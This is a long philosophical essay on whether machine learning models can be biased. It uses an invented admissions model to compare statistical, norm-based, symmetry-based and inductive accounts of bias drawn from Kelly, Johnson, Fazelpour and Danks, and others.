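# Whether a Machine Learning System Can Be Biased, and How Its Bias Differs from That of an Agent with Motives

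## What bias means and what a learned model is

Bias is a tendency in one direction. The word applies to people, such as a referee who favours the home side, and to objects that have no opinions, such as a coin that comes up heads too often. According to Combatting Bias, a Dutch research project, the word entered English in the 1570s from the game of boules, where it described a ball weighted on one side so that it rolls in a curve. Its figurative use for a leaning of the mind came later. Since the 1990s scholars have also written about bias in computer systems, and much of that writing now concerns machine learning, in which a program extracts a pattern from examples instead of following a rule that someone wrote. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a program can be biased and, if it can, whether its bias is the same sort of thing as a person's.

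Gabbrielle Johnson's *Varieties of Bias* (2024) introduces the problem with an invented applicant, Mary, who is rejected by three graduate programmes in mathematics. The evaluator at the first is Mr T, who has written a series of books arguing that women are naturally worse than men at abstract, logical thinking. The evaluator at the second is Ms O, who professes egalitarian principles but finds Mary less suitable, for reasons that she never puts into words and that would not survive questioning. The third programme uses software called MatGPT. Its developers trained it on records of past students, in particular on which of those admitted went on to successful careers in mathematics. MatGPT therefore learned from students' later outcomes rather than from the verdicts of an earlier evaluator like Mr T, and outcomes seem a much more respectable basis for learning.

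All three evaluators get from "Mary is a woman" to "Mary is unsuitable", but by different routes. Mr T has a belief that he openly defends. Ms O automatically associates women with being bad at mathematics, though she would sincerely deny it. MatGPT, as Johnson describes it, calculates how closely an applicant resembles the examples in its training records, where most of the successful people are men. It has no opinion to avow or deny. All three can seem biased, since Mary gets the same letter from each. It can also seem that MatGPT is biased only figuratively, in the way that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold.

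### Random and systematic error

The least disputed kind of bias is that of measuring instruments. If someone cuts the first 2 cm off a clinic's tape measure, every patient measures 2 cm too tall, so a woman of 170 cm measures 172 cm. The average error stays at +2 cm however many patients the clinic measures. A second clinic has an intact tape but a careless nurse, whose readings are off by about 3 cm, too high as often as too low. Her errors tend to cancel in an average, whose typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. Over a hundred patients, it falls from 3 cm to 0.3 cm.

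The JCGM, the joint committee responsible for the international vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the part of measurement error that stays constant, or varies predictably, when someone repeats the measurement. Random error is the part that varies unpredictably, and people generally assume that it averages out to zero. Anyone who knows about the missing two centimetres can subtract them, but nobody can correct one of the careless nurse's readings, because nobody knows in which direction it was wrong.

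A biased method can still be more accurate than an unbiased one. For a single patient, the cut tape's squared error is always 4, while the nurse's averages 9. The same goes for people. Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, imagines a basketball referee who gets a certain kind of foul wrong at random, against either team. A review of Kelly's book *Bias* (2022) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews contrasts this referee, who is incompetent, with one who is biased because he is disposed to favour a team. The biased referee might well make fewer mistakes over a season.

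Statisticians have a formal version of the cut tape. An estimator is a recipe for guessing an unknown quantity from a sample, and its bias is

bias = E[estimate] − true value

where E[estimate], the expected value, is the average that the recipe would give over all the samples one might have drawn. The bias belongs to the recipe and not to any one guess. This is easy to get wrong. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, a paper on the concepts behind algorithmic bias, illustrates the idea with a sample of people who average 210 cm, from a population that averages 170, and treats the 40 cm gap as the bias. But that gap is the error of one sample. To find the bias one has to ask what would happen if the researchers drew the sample again and again in the same way. If they choose people at random, tall samples and short samples balance, and the sample average has no bias, however freakish the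 sample they happen to be holding. If they pin the sign-up sheet near the top of a notice board, which is another of Stinson's examples, tall people keep turning up in sample after sample. The average excess over 170 is then the bias.

The notice board might suggest that statistical bias always comes from bad sampling. It doesn't. Take a population in which half the people are 160 cm tall and half are 180. The mean is 170, everyone is 10 cm away from it, and so the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 100. Now estimate that variance from two people chosen at random. A quarter of the time both are short, a quarter of the time both are tall, and in those cases the two heights are identical and the estimate is 0. The other half of the time there is one of each and the estimate is 100. On average the recipe gives 50, half the right answer. The sampling was perfect and nobody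 had an axe to grind; the fault is in the formula, which measures spread around the sample's own mean instead of the population's. (Dividing the sum of squares by one less than the number of people repairs it. The estimates become 0 and 200, and they average 100.)

### Biases of the mind, and bias as an accusation

Psychologists usually use "bias" to mean cognitive bias, a pattern in human judgement that departs from logic or probability theory in a predictable direction. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who made the subject famous in the 1970s, traced such patterns to mental shortcuts, such as judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Their critic Gerd Gigerenzer replied that such shortcuts often do as well as slower methods. On either view, a person can make these errors without a motive.

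Motivated bias arises because the agent wants a certain conclusion or outcome, as a father may want his daughter's violin playing to be good. Prejudice is an unfair judgement of people, made in advance because of the group they belong to, and it may or may not have a motive. Mr T is prejudiced on any reading of the story, but Johnson does not say whether he needs women to be bad at mathematics or believes they are only because he has read a lot of bad science.

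The word also has a pejorative sense, used to criticise, and a neutral sense, used only to describe a lean. In *The Importance of Being Partial*, the philosopher Louise Antony (2022) takes the neutral sense to be the basic one. Her example is a slightly bent coin, which lands more often with the concave side up. Stage magicians delight audiences with such coins, and using one is wrong only when somebody bets with it against people who think it is fair. Berker (2025), however, argues in *Comments on Kelly* against positing a separate non-pejorative sense. Kelly, who had relied on the distinction in his book, replied in *In defense of bias* (2025) and rejected the suggestion that every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse.

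People can agree on every fact about a model and still think they disagree, because they understand the word "biased" differently. A statistician who reports that a model is biased may mean that its predictions are on average 3 per cent too high, while a rejected applicant who reads the same sentence will take it as an accusation.

### How a model learns

MatGPT is imaginary, but universities do build models like it. *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) uses the prediction of "student success" as its running example. The standard method for building such models is called supervised learning.

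Training starts with examples. Each past student has a row of features, which are facts such as exam marks, courses taken and school attended, and a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. Somebody has to decide what the label is. Fazelpour and Danks point out that success could mean grades, salary after graduation, the prestige of an employer or the respect of fellow students, and each choice would produce a different model. MatGPT's label is a successful career in mathematics, which its developers would have to turn into something they can count.

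The next step is to fit the model to the data. Suppose a simple model multiplies each feature by a number called a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The weights start at arbitrary values, so the first scores are useless. The training program compares each score with the label (1 for a student who succeeded, 0 for one who did not), calculates which small changes to the weights would reduce the total mismatch, makes those changes and repeats the process, perhaps thousands of times. It stops when further changes no longer reduce the mismatch. The final weights, together with the formula that uses them, are the model.

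Before anyone relies on the model, its developers should check its predictions against labelled examples that it did not train on. Google's *Supervised Learning*, a page from an introductory course, treats this evaluation as a separate stage, because a model that has in effect memorised its training examples will predict those excellently but fail on new people. After this check, the model is applied to Mary, whose file has features but no label, and it produces a score, say 0.41.

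Nobody in this process wrote a rule about women or about who is good at mathematics. Johnson's version of MatGPT, which scores applicants by their similarity to past successes, works on the same principle but uses less arithmetic. If most of the past successes are men and anything in the file varies with sex, Mary starts out less similar to them.

The records also lack career outcomes for applicants whom the university rejected. Fazelpour and Danks discuss this as the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which cases have a label. MatGPT's labels are career outcomes, not committee decisions, but past committees still chose who got the chance to have those careers. If they admitted few women, the model has few women to learn from, and the data can't show how the women they rejected would have done.

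The language models behind chatbots are first trained in much the same way, except that the label for each stretch of text is the text that follows it, so nobody has to write labels by hand. Further training then makes the models more likely to give answers that human raters or other programs score highly.

### Learning algorithm, model and deployed system

People who argue about "biased algorithms" are often talking about different things. The learning algorithm is the procedure that adjusts the weights. It contains nothing about Mary or mathematics, and the same procedure could fit a model of house prices. The model is the result of running that procedure on a particular set of data. The deployed system includes the model, the application form that supplies its inputs, the threshold below which an applicant fails (perhaps 0.5), the administrator who may overrule it, and the way the university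 uses the score.

Fazelpour and Danks write L for the learning algorithm, D for the dataset and M for the model, and note that debates about algorithmic bias are nearly always about M. But Stinson found "algorithm" used for anything from bare mathematics to an entire computer system in its social setting. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2019, has "algorithmic" in its title but refers to automated decision systems in its text. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Abeba Birhane writes that "algorithmic bias" most often refers to problems in the model but is also shorthand for faults at any stage, from framing the problem to deployment.

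Two people can seem to disagree about whether a system is biased when they are talking about different things. "It's only mathematics, it can't be biased" is somewhat plausible if it refers to the procedure that adjusts the model's weights. "It turns away women who would have done well" describes a deployed system, so both claims could be true of MatGPT at the same time.

Stinson gives an example that involves no machine learning. In the 2020–21 school year, Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order, then did not hire enough teachers in time. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for school to start. Alphabetical order harms no one at a conference registration desk, but here it determined which pupils had to wait for a teacher.

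Fazelpour and Danks observe that the same code can be unbiased at one university and biased at another. This might happen if the first university's applicants all had access to advanced courses in school, so that a transcript with few of them did signal weak preparation, while many of the women applying to the second came from schools that never offered those courses. The model's weights would be identical at both universities, but its scores would be too low for women at the second. How the university uses the score also matters, since a low score could lead it to reject Mary or to offer her a mentor. In *AI biases as asymmetries*, a review of competing definitions, Waters and Honenberger (2025) recommend that anyone who alleges bias in an AI system say which standard it violates. It would also help to say which object violates that standard.

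### Four answers

On Kelly's account, MatGPT can be biased, because a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness, and a program can depart from a standard as steadily as a person can. Antony and Johnson point out that evidence alone never settles what to conclude about new cases, so every learner needs some bias to reach a conclusion. MatGPT therefore has biases for the same reason that Mr T and Ms O do, whatever else is wrong with them. A reply popular among machine learning researchers is that the model only passes on what it received, so the bias lies in the data or in the people who collected and used it. The most restrictive answer is that bias in the full sense needs a motive, something that the agent wants to be true or wants to happen. If that is right, Mr T may well be biased, Ms O is a hard case, and MatGPT is wrong about Mary but not biased in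 the full sense.

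## The view that bias is any systematic departure from a standard

In *Bias*, Thomas Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. The definition does not mention minds, wishes or social groups, and Kelly thinks that prejudiced evaluators, bent coins and admissions software can all be biased for this same basic reason. On this view, finding out whether MatGPT is biased requires a standard that applies to its scores and evidence about whether the scores systematically depart from it.

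### What the definition requires

The word "systematic" excludes a referee who gets fouls wrong at random, however often he does it. The word "genuine" excludes standards that somebody has merely laid down, or that only record what is usual. If a dictator decrees that newspapers must praise him, a paper that consistently refuses isn't biased for that reason.

Johnson lists moral, practical and epistemic norms among the genuine ones. An epistemic norm is a norm for belief, such as the norm that people should believe what their evidence supports. Someone who reasons towards the conclusion he would like, or deliberately avoids looking into the matter, violates that norm. An evaluator could violate it by ignoring Mary's excellent marks in mathematics. An evaluator who refused to consider any woman would violate a moral norm of respect. An extract from Kelly's introduction, published in Princeton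 Alumni Weekly, begins with Plato's suggestion that true courage is most likely to be found among philosophers. Readers suspect bias because they would expect that answer only from a philosopher.

Kelly uses "norms" when the departure deserves criticism and "standards of correctness" when it does not. A fair coin lands heads half the time in the long run. A coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time departs from that standard, but the departure does not deserve criticism.

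If Kelly is right, everyone who alleges bias assumes some standard, and many disputes about bias are about that standard. He also uses the account to explain the "bias blind spot", people's tendency to think themselves less biased than others. People judge their own conduct by norms they already accept, so they usually find that it conforms. They judge others by the same norms, which those others may not share. A 2023 review of the book in Public Discourse gives an example. The reviewer, a former teacher who opposes abortion, had a colleague who was perplexed about how someone with that view could teach the subject fairly. When the reviewer asked whether she would be just as perplexed about a professor on her own side, she replied, "But that's different." Developers who care about accuracy and test their model only for accuracy similarly risk overlooking its bias by other standards.

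The right standard can also depend on a role. In Kelly's example, Frieda is convinced before a trial that the defendant is guilty. She is biased if she is the judge, but not if she is a witness who saw him do it. The standard for a model could likewise depend on its use. Suppose a model predicts which applicants the committees of the 1990s would have admitted. Even if it gave women low scores, a historian studying those committees could find no fault with it, because the committees did too. But the same model would be badly biased if it were used to decide whom to admit.

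Bias in the pejorative sense isn't always the wrong choice. The Public Discourse review describes a basketball referee who must fix the deciding game of the NBA finals or terrorists will murder his family. He should fix the game, even though he would be biased in doing so.

### Treating like cases alike

Many of the standards that matter for bias share a feature that Kelly calls symmetry. They require treating like cases alike, where the relevant likeness depends on the context. Equally qualified applicants should have equal chances of admission regardless of race or sex. A referee who calls a foul at one end of the court should call the same foul at the other. Symmetry also applies to coins, since a fair coin is equally likely to land on either side.

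The norm permits treating people differently when they differ in relevant ways. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a team is not biased because it hires the better players, and a judge is not biased because she convicts only the defendants against whom the evidence is overwhelming. Suppose MatGPT gives Mary 0.41 and gives Mark, who has the same marks, 0.55. That looks like a violation of symmetry, but suppose also that Mark once won a mathematics competition and Mary never entered one. Whether the two are still "like cases" depends on whether competitions show mathematical ability or only show who had a teacher who knew about them, and the norm cannot settle that.

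Kelly also does not think that the symmetry norm must always be followed. He discusses Buridan's ass, a donkey standing midway between two identical bales of hay. It would starve if it insisted on treating them alike, so it has good reason to treat them differently. But if it always went left, it would seem biased towards the left, at least to anyone who thinks the symmetry norm applies to the bales.

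### People are not the only carriers

According to the publisher's summary of the book, Kelly holds a "robust pluralism", on which "a radical diversity of things are genuinely biased". People, beliefs, samples, laws, procedures, verdicts and coins can all be biased, and none of these is the fundamental source of the others' bias.

Kelly's extract gives some reason to doubt the common assumption that bias starts in somebody's mind. On that assumption, MatGPT is biased only through its connection with a biased person, just as a diet is healthy only because it makes people healthy. The phrase "healthy diet" would mean nothing without healthy people. But a reformer who condemns the criminal justice system as racially biased and a conservative who complains of a left-wing press are both talking about institutions, at least in the first instance. Their complaints make sense even if they haven't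 found a guilty individual.

The main argument for pluralism is that a biased process can produce an unbiased outcome, and an unbiased process can produce a biased one. The first couldn't happen if a process were biased only because of what it produced. The second couldn't happen if an outcome were biased only because it inherited the bias of its process. The Public Discourse review describes a case of each. In the first, a pollster surveys the United States by interviewing a thousand people from one small city in central California. The method is biased, but the result is unbiased because the city happens to match the country's makeup perfectly. The second is a request to ChatGPT for a randomly generated description of the reviewer's philosophical work. The process favours nobody, but the description happens to exaggerate the reviewer's importance.

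These cases prove a little less than they seem to. The pollster's method would fail in almost any other city, so someone could still say that a process is biased because of the outcomes it *tends* to produce. Models can still be biased on this view, since they also have such tendencies. The ChatGPT case is weaker. One flattering paragraph errs in one direction, but it is hard to see what makes the error systematic, unless the point is that all its exaggerations are in the same direction.

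Machine learning provides a better example. Suppose a university trains a model on the records of 2,000 past students picked at random. By chance, the sample includes four students from a small fishing town, three of whom dropped out, although students from that town generally do as well as anyone. The trained model takes 0.05 off the score of every applicant from the town. If the university repeated the sampling and training many times, the effect would average out to zero, so the training process is not biased against the town. But this particular model is, because it makes the same deduction for every applicant from there for as long as the university uses it. Training is one process, and the model it produces is another, which turns files into scores, so a chance error in the first can become a systematic error in the second.

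No one in this story dislikes fishing towns or has chosen a slanted method. Yet on Kelly's account, the sentence "the model is biased against applicants from the town" is literally true. It describes the model rather than the developers, who need not have done anything biased. It also means more than that the admissions are unfair, because the model would underrate those applicants even if an administrator corrected every score by hand. Someone who thinks that full bias needs a motive can accept all of this and reply that the word "biased" attributes less to the model than to Mr T. Pluralism alone doesn't answer that objection, but it does remove one reason for calling the model's bias a figure of speech, the belief that all bias has to come from a biased person.

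A system can also differ from its parts in whether it is biased. The standard example is a trial whose verdict is fairer because both lawyers are thoroughly partisan. Similarly, a bank could get unbiased valuations by averaging two house-price models, one always 3 per cent too high and the other always 3 per cent too low. Unbiased parts can also make a biased system. Suppose each model is 3 per cent too high or 3 per cent too low with equal chance, independently of the other, and the bank always uses the higher figure. Each model is unbiased and would pass a test on its own, but the bank's valuations would be 1.5 per cent too high on average, because the higher figure is too low only when both models are, which happens a quarter of the time.

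### The same idea applied to algorithms

Philosophers had begun to treat algorithms in this way before Kelly's book appeared. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) used "bias" in what they called an older, more neutral sense, to mean deviation from a standard. Bias can therefore be statistical, moral, legal, social or psychological, depending on the type of standard, and the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. In the American labour statistics they cite, 7.8 per cent of aerospace engineers and 97 per cent of speech and language pathologists were women. Both professions deviate from the proportion of women in the population, but it is a separate question whether either deviates from a moral standard. Danks and London note that, given the history of discrimination against women at work, the numbers alone may be better evidence of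 discrimination in engineering than in speech and language pathology. Kelly is stricter, holding that a population average is only a fact about what is usual, so deviating from it is not in itself a departure from a genuine norm.

Their main example is a self-driving car intended for the whole United States but trained only in Pittsburgh. The car may be unbiased relative to how people drive in Pittsburgh but biased relative to how Americans drive, because it has learned local customs as if they were general ones. They then imagine the car in the United Kingdom, where it would drive on the wrong side of the road. They attribute this failure to "transfer context", meaning use outside the intended setting, because the car was meant for the United States. If the developers had meant it for the whole world, the same failure would count as a fault in the training data.

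So whether a model is biased depends on what people intended, and inspecting its weights could not settle the question. The model can still be literally biased relative to what they intended, just as a coat can be literally too small for a particular person.

Danks and London distinguish three other ways in which bias can arise. An algorithm may use information it should not, such as a legally protected characteristic. It may also process the data in a slanted way, which developers often do deliberately because a formula with some statistical bias can give steadier results on small samples. Finally, a user may misread the output, for instance by mistaking a statistical association for the strength of a cause.

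Some of their cases involve a forced choice between biases. If the law forbids the use of a feature that helps predict the outcome, a model will be biased either by the legal standard, because it uses the feature, or by the statistical one, because it ignores it. They also describe developers who deliberately make a healthcare model statistically biased so that it will be morally unbiased, by training it on data that reflect the population as it ought to be rather than as it is.

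Four years later, Fazelpour and Danks tightened the definition of algorithmic bias to *systematic* deviation in an algorithm's output, performance or impact, relative to some norm or standard. They also respond to the "neutrality thesis", which holds that algorithms are mathematical objects and so cannot embody values. On this view an algorithm is like a hammer, which isn't biased, though someone can use it in a biased way. They answer that an algorithm makes certain decisions possible, and so embodies the view that those decisions are worth making. Developers also fit it to score well on some measure of success, and a different measure would have produced a different algorithm.

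The norm-theoretic account doesn't require an algorithm to have values, only that its output can be right or wrong by some standard. A defender of neutrality could therefore be right that these values are the developers' and not the algorithm's, and the algorithm could still be biased. A bathroom scale that always shows two kilos too many is biased whatever its maker valued. A model that scores applicants is more like the scale than like a hammer, which has no output that can be right or wrong.

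The most recent of these proposals, by Waters and Honenberger, defines bias more narrowly, as the "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". They argue that "deviation from a standard" covers far too much. Any crime would be a bias, since it deviates from the standard of legal behaviour, and so would the performance of an athlete who fails a tryout that only 2 per cent of candidates pass. (Requiring the deviation to be systematic would exclude a single burglary, but not a professional burglar's repeated ones.) Their definition builds on Kelly's remark that typical cases of bias involve violations of symmetry, but makes this a requirement for all cases.

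An AI system can contain asymmetries in how developers collect data, how much data they have about each group, what the data contain, how the algorithm handles the data, how accurate the model is about different parts of the world, and what final decisions result. Most of these are harmless and some are necessary. A hospital, for example, wants a model that treats high-risk patients differently from low-risk ones. Waters and Honenberger therefore need a separate account of when a bias is bad, and they give three grounds.

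An *error bias* makes some part of the system represent what it is supposed to represent less accurately, as an unrepresentative sample does. An *unfair inequality bias* gives individuals or groups an unfair share of something, including attention. A *process bias* departs from an ideal of good procedure, such as the rules of logic or probability. One case can involve more than one of these biases. In one imagined case, a charity has promised to rank requests for emergency food first by need and then by distance from its stores, but its staff put every request from certain places at the bottom of the list. This breaks the charity's stated procedure and is arguably also unfair to the people who live in those places.

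The remedy depends on which ground applies. If a model of consumers is inaccurate about women because its training data included too few of them, more data about women should help. If a model accurately predicts that poor applicants will struggle, more data will not help, and the complaint has to be about how the university uses the prediction.

Waters and Honenberger's definition is tidy but broad, since any system that draws a distinction has an asymmetry. Calling a model biased is then barely informative, and the argument moves to whether the bias is acceptable. The phrase "contextually relevant" keeps the definition from applying to everything, but it provides no way to tell which symmetries are relevant.

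### Mispronunciation, long division and a bad referee

Kelly himself raises two counterexamples to this broad definition. Someone may mispronounce certain words the same way every time, like a person who always says "girdle" for "Gödel", in Johnson's example. Someone else may make the same mistake in every long division. If she always leaves out a zero in the middle of the answer, she will get 12 instead of 102 when she divides 1,224 by 12. Both people depart systematically from a standard of correctness, but it would be odd to call either of them biased.

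Russell, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, adds some harder cases. One is a person who regularly commits a fallacy such as affirming the consequent. He reasons that if it rained, the street is wet, and the street is wet, so it rained, although someone may have washed the street. Another is a basketball referee. A player with the ball who runs into a defender commits a foul called charging, but if the defender moved sideways into his path, the defender commits a foul called blocking. Russell's referee always calls charging, even when the defender moved, and he makes this mistake equally often against both teams. His mistakes are systematic, so he is biased by Kelly's definition, but Russell thinks he is just incompetent.

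Kelly's general reply is that he offers what Rudolf Carnap called an explication, which replaces a loose everyday concept with one that is more precise and more useful for theory. He never offered an exact analysis, with conditions that fit every use of the word and nothing else, and an explication may depart "at the margins" from ordinary usage. Zoologists made a similar change when they stopped counting whales as fish, and nobody thinks sailors refuted it by continuing to call whales fish.

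This seems good enough for "Gödel". Russell objects that bad logic is not a marginal case, and that a definition which makes every habitual fallacy a bias is no longer about bias. He considers whether Kelly could say that the rules of logic are mere standards of correctness, like those for coins. He answers that we criticise people for invalid arguments, and Kelly takes such criticism to separate norms from mere standards. But Russell relies on his own sense of ordinary usage. Psychologists count such errors as cognitive biases and don't seem to be misusing the word, so it is unclear whether habitual fallacies are biases.

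A bigger problem for the definition is that Kelly allows for an "unbiased jerk", who is equally unpleasant to everyone. Russell compares him to the American football coach Vince Lombardi, one of whose players said that he treated everyone the same, like dogs. If there is a norm of respect, such a man systematically departs from it, so he should be biased by Kelly's definition. Russell finds it puzzling that Kelly calls him unbiased. The explication reply doesn't help, because Kelly himself follows ordinary usage here, contrary to his own definition.

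Symmetry explains the case much better. The jerk violates a norm, but not one about treating like cases alike. The person who says "girdle" doesn't violate such a norm either, because she doesn't pronounce "Gödel" correctly when the name belongs to someone else. If she mispronounced only foreign names and never tried to learn them, people might well call this bias.

Symmetry also casts doubt on Russell's verdict about the referee. The referee's errors fall equally on both teams, but they all favour defenders over attackers. They would hurt a team that relies on driving at the basket more than one that shoots from a distance, and the first team's coach might reasonably say that the referee is biased against attacking players. Whether he seems biased or merely incompetent depends on whether one compares attackers with defenders or one team with the other.

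This shows how flexible the symmetry test is. Nearly every regular mistake treats some cases differently from others, because otherwise it would have no pattern. The woman who leaves out zeros gets 144 ÷ 12 right and 1,224 ÷ 12 wrong. This asymmetry doesn't matter, because sums have no claim to equal treatment. So Kelly's definition relies on symmetry to exclude the jerk, but to apply the symmetry test we have to judge which likenesses matter. The account is still useful as a pattern for arguing about bias, but people have to supply the standard themselves.

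### A model that is merely bad at its task

A model's repeatable errors count as a systematic departure only if they lean the same way across many different cases. A tired evaluator may give the same file 0.4 on Monday and 0.6 on Friday, but a model like MatGPT, once trained, gives the same file the same score every time, so all its mistakes are repeatable. If repeatability were enough, every imperfect model would be biased. A model that is too generous to some applicants and too harsh to others, with no pattern in who gets which, is inaccurate but not biased.

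Suppose a model gives every university applicant a score that is 0.1 too low. The error is systematic, but it favours no one. A statistician would call the model biased, and for Waters and Honenberger it would be a candidate for error bias. Fazelpour and Danks also allow that algorithmic biases can leave everyone worse off without favouring one group over another. If the university admits the fifty highest scorers, the error makes no difference, because the ranking stays the same. If it admits everyone above 0.5, some good applicants lose their places. They can fairly complain that the model is wrong, but it would be strange for them to say it was biased against them, since it lowers everyone's score by the same amount.

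A third model treats high marks as good and low marks as bad, because its developers don't know that in German schools 1 is the best mark and 6 the worst. It will reject excellent German students and accept very weak ones. An engineer would call this a bug. A German student with straight 1s who loses her place to an equally good student from France could fairly call it a bias against good German students. On Kelly's account, both can be right, because a bias is a kind of pattern and a bug can cause it.

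A model is biased in the neutral sense whenever its errors tend in one direction. It is biased in the pejorative sense only if those errors also fall unequally on people with the same claim to what the model helps to distribute. MatGPT meets that condition if it gives lower scores to women who would have succeeded in mathematics than to men who would have done equally well.

### Whether a coin is really biased

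All of this assumes that "biased" has a neutral sense, which Berker doubts. He argues that Kelly relies on the distinction between the neutral and pejorative senses in two places and that it works in neither. The first is Kelly's defence against counterexamples, where he can sometimes class an awkward case under the neutral sense, which requires no genuine norm. The second is his reply to scepticism about the external world. Kelly concedes to the sceptic that we are biased against the idea that, say, we are dreaming our whole lives, but maintains that we can still know it to be false. This position sounds tolerable only if the bias is not a fault.

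In his reply, *In defense of bias*, Kelly defends the neutral uses of the word as well as this "biased knowing", and offers a view of what non-pejorative biases are. (Against Johnson, the same reply denies that bias is always a way of coping with inconclusive evidence.)

If Berker is right, calling a coin "biased" is either a misuse of the word or a criticism, meaning that the coin is no good for a fair toss. The second reading works for a gambler, but not for Antony's stage magicians, who want a bent coin. The weighted balls of the old game that gave English the word are even harder for Berker to explain, because their curved path makes the game interesting and a ball with no bias would be defective. Given that origin, it would be surprising if the neutral use were simply a mistake, so Kelly has the stronger argument on this point.

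Whether "bias" has a neutral sense matters more for algorithms. If it has none, the "deviation" of Danks and London is not a meaning of "bias" but at most a technical term with the same spelling, and the harmless biases of Waters and Honenberger are not biases. A company that admitted to "bias" in its model would always be admitting a fault. If the word does have a neutral sense, models can be biased as literally as coins can, but the admission then concedes very little, and a university's lawyer could readily agree that MatGPT is biased in just the way a bent coin is.

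Mary would want more than that, and she needs a genuine norm that MatGPT's scores violate. MatGPT can violate a norm of fair treatment even though it can't follow one, just as a law can. A law that taxed only redheads would be unfair, and biased in the pejorative sense, even if every legislator who voted for it had misread the bill. One may object that norms apply only to those who can follow them, and that nobody can reason with a table of weights, but the same objection would exempt the law. Only the university, however, could apologize for such a violation.

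## The view that every learner needs a bias

Nobody in MatGPT's records is exactly like Mary, so MatGPT has to generalise from those records to score her. Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist, argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) that examples alone never justify a generalisation. A program that learns from examples also needs a bias, which Mitchell defined as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples (quoted in Gordon and desJardins's survey of the subject). Researchers now usually call this "inductive bias", since induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones.

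Antony and Johnson think that people also need biases to learn, and that this reveals what bias is. On their view, Mary can't complain that MatGPT is biased and a proper evaluator wouldn't be, because every evaluator who reaches a verdict about her has some bias. Her complaint has to be about MatGPT's particular biases.

### Eight rules that fit the same records

Suppose a university records whether each student took advanced mathematics at school, won a competition, and had a reference from a mathematician. If we write the three answers in order, using 1 for yes and 0 for no, there are eight kinds of student, from 000 to 111. A rule for predicting who will finish the degree gives a yes or a no for each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

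So far the university has seen five of the eight kinds. Students of kinds 000, 001 and 010 dropped out, while those of kinds 100 and 111 finished. Mary is a 101, meaning she took advanced mathematics and has the reference but never won a competition. The university has no record of students of her kind, or of kinds 011 and 110.

The five observations determine what a rule must predict for five kinds and leave the other three open, so 2³ = 8 rules still fit. Four of them predict that Mary will finish and four that she will drop out. They also split four to four on 011 and on 110, so a vote among the rules would tie on all three kinds. Data on more students of the kinds already on record would not change this. Even if the university had seen every kind except Mary's, two rules would remain, one predicting that she will finish and the other that she will drop out. Riddle (1999) makes the general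 point in a lecture note on machine learning that a learner with no prior assumptions has no rational basis for classifying any case it has not seen.

Now suppose the learning program can use only rules that consist of one feature or its negation, such as "won a competition" or "did not win a competition". There are six of these, and the records rule out five. "Won a competition" fails because the 010 students won one and dropped out, and "had a reference" fails because the 001 students had one and also dropped out. All three negations fail because they predict that the 000 students would finish. Only "took advanced mathematics" is left, and it predicts that Mary will finish.

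A program with a different bias could reject Mary on the same evidence. The rule "took advanced mathematics, and had either both a prize and a reference or neither" also fits all five observations, but it predicts that she will drop out. People find this rule strange because they expect simple rules to be true more often than complicated ones, and that expectation is also a bias. BYU's *Inductive Bias*, a set of slides from a computer science course, lists this preference for simplicity, known as Occam's razor, as a common way to generalise.

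If the strange rule were true, the single-feature program could never find it, because the first student like Mary to drop out would leave the program with no rules. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, called this a fundamental difficulty for the methods of their day. A program that can express concepts only in a fixed language may be unable to describe the right concept, and so unable to learn it. They proposed a framework for programs that extend their own language, and Gordon and desJardins later described the choice of a bias as a search that a program can carry out. This makes a bad initial bias less harmful, but the program still needs a bias, because many extensions would fit the same records and it needs some basis for choosing among them.

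The bias of a modern neural network comes from its design and training procedure, which make some of the rules that fit the data much easier to learn than others. It seldom takes the form of a short list of permitted rules, because these networks can represent a vast range of them. A network may be biased even before training. Depending on how its designers rescale the signals between layers, a network with random weights may spread its predictions evenly over the classes or assign nearly every input to the same one.

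### Different lessons from three red balls

An inductive bias can also make some outcomes more probable without ruling any out. Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Inductive Bias* (2007) illustrates this with an urn of ten red and white balls, from which someone draws without putting any back. One observer knows that the urn holds five of each colour. Another knows only that somebody picked a number at random between 0 and 1 and used it as the chance of red for each ball. Both give a 50 per cent chance that the first ball is red.

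The first three balls are red. The observer who knows the urn's contents now puts the chance of another red at 2/7, since two of the remaining seven balls are red. The other observer takes three reds as evidence that the random number was high, and raises the chance of another to 4/5. They began with the same forecast and saw the same balls, but their forecasts moved in opposite directions because they started with different priors, the probabilities they gave to whole sequences of balls.

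The closest thing to having no bias would be to treat every sequence of colours as equally likely. The chance of red on the next draw would then be 1/2 after three reds, and still 1/2 after three thousand from a bigger urn. Yudkowsky notes that someone with this prior would never learn anything, not even anything false. If the eight rules that split four to four about Mary are equally likely, they are a smaller example of the same problem.

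Yudkowsky distinguishes inductive bias, a systematic direction in how beliefs change, from statistical bias, a systematic direction in errors. A good inductive bias makes learning faster, while a bad one slows it down or leads it in the wrong direction. For example, an observer who wrongly believes that an urn holds five red and five white balls will grow more confident that the next ball is white after each red ball is removed.

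### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s, David Wolpert proved a general version of this result, known as the no-free-lunch theorem. He showed that every learning algorithm has the same average score on inputs outside its training examples if we average over all possible target functions (every rule that might have been the true one) and count each equally.

In the university's case, eight rules might be true and three kinds of applicant are left to predict. Any set of three predictions gets an average of 1.5 right over the eight rules. The program that picks "took advanced mathematics" therefore scores 1.5, as do a program that tosses a coin and a program that always predicts the opposite of the first.

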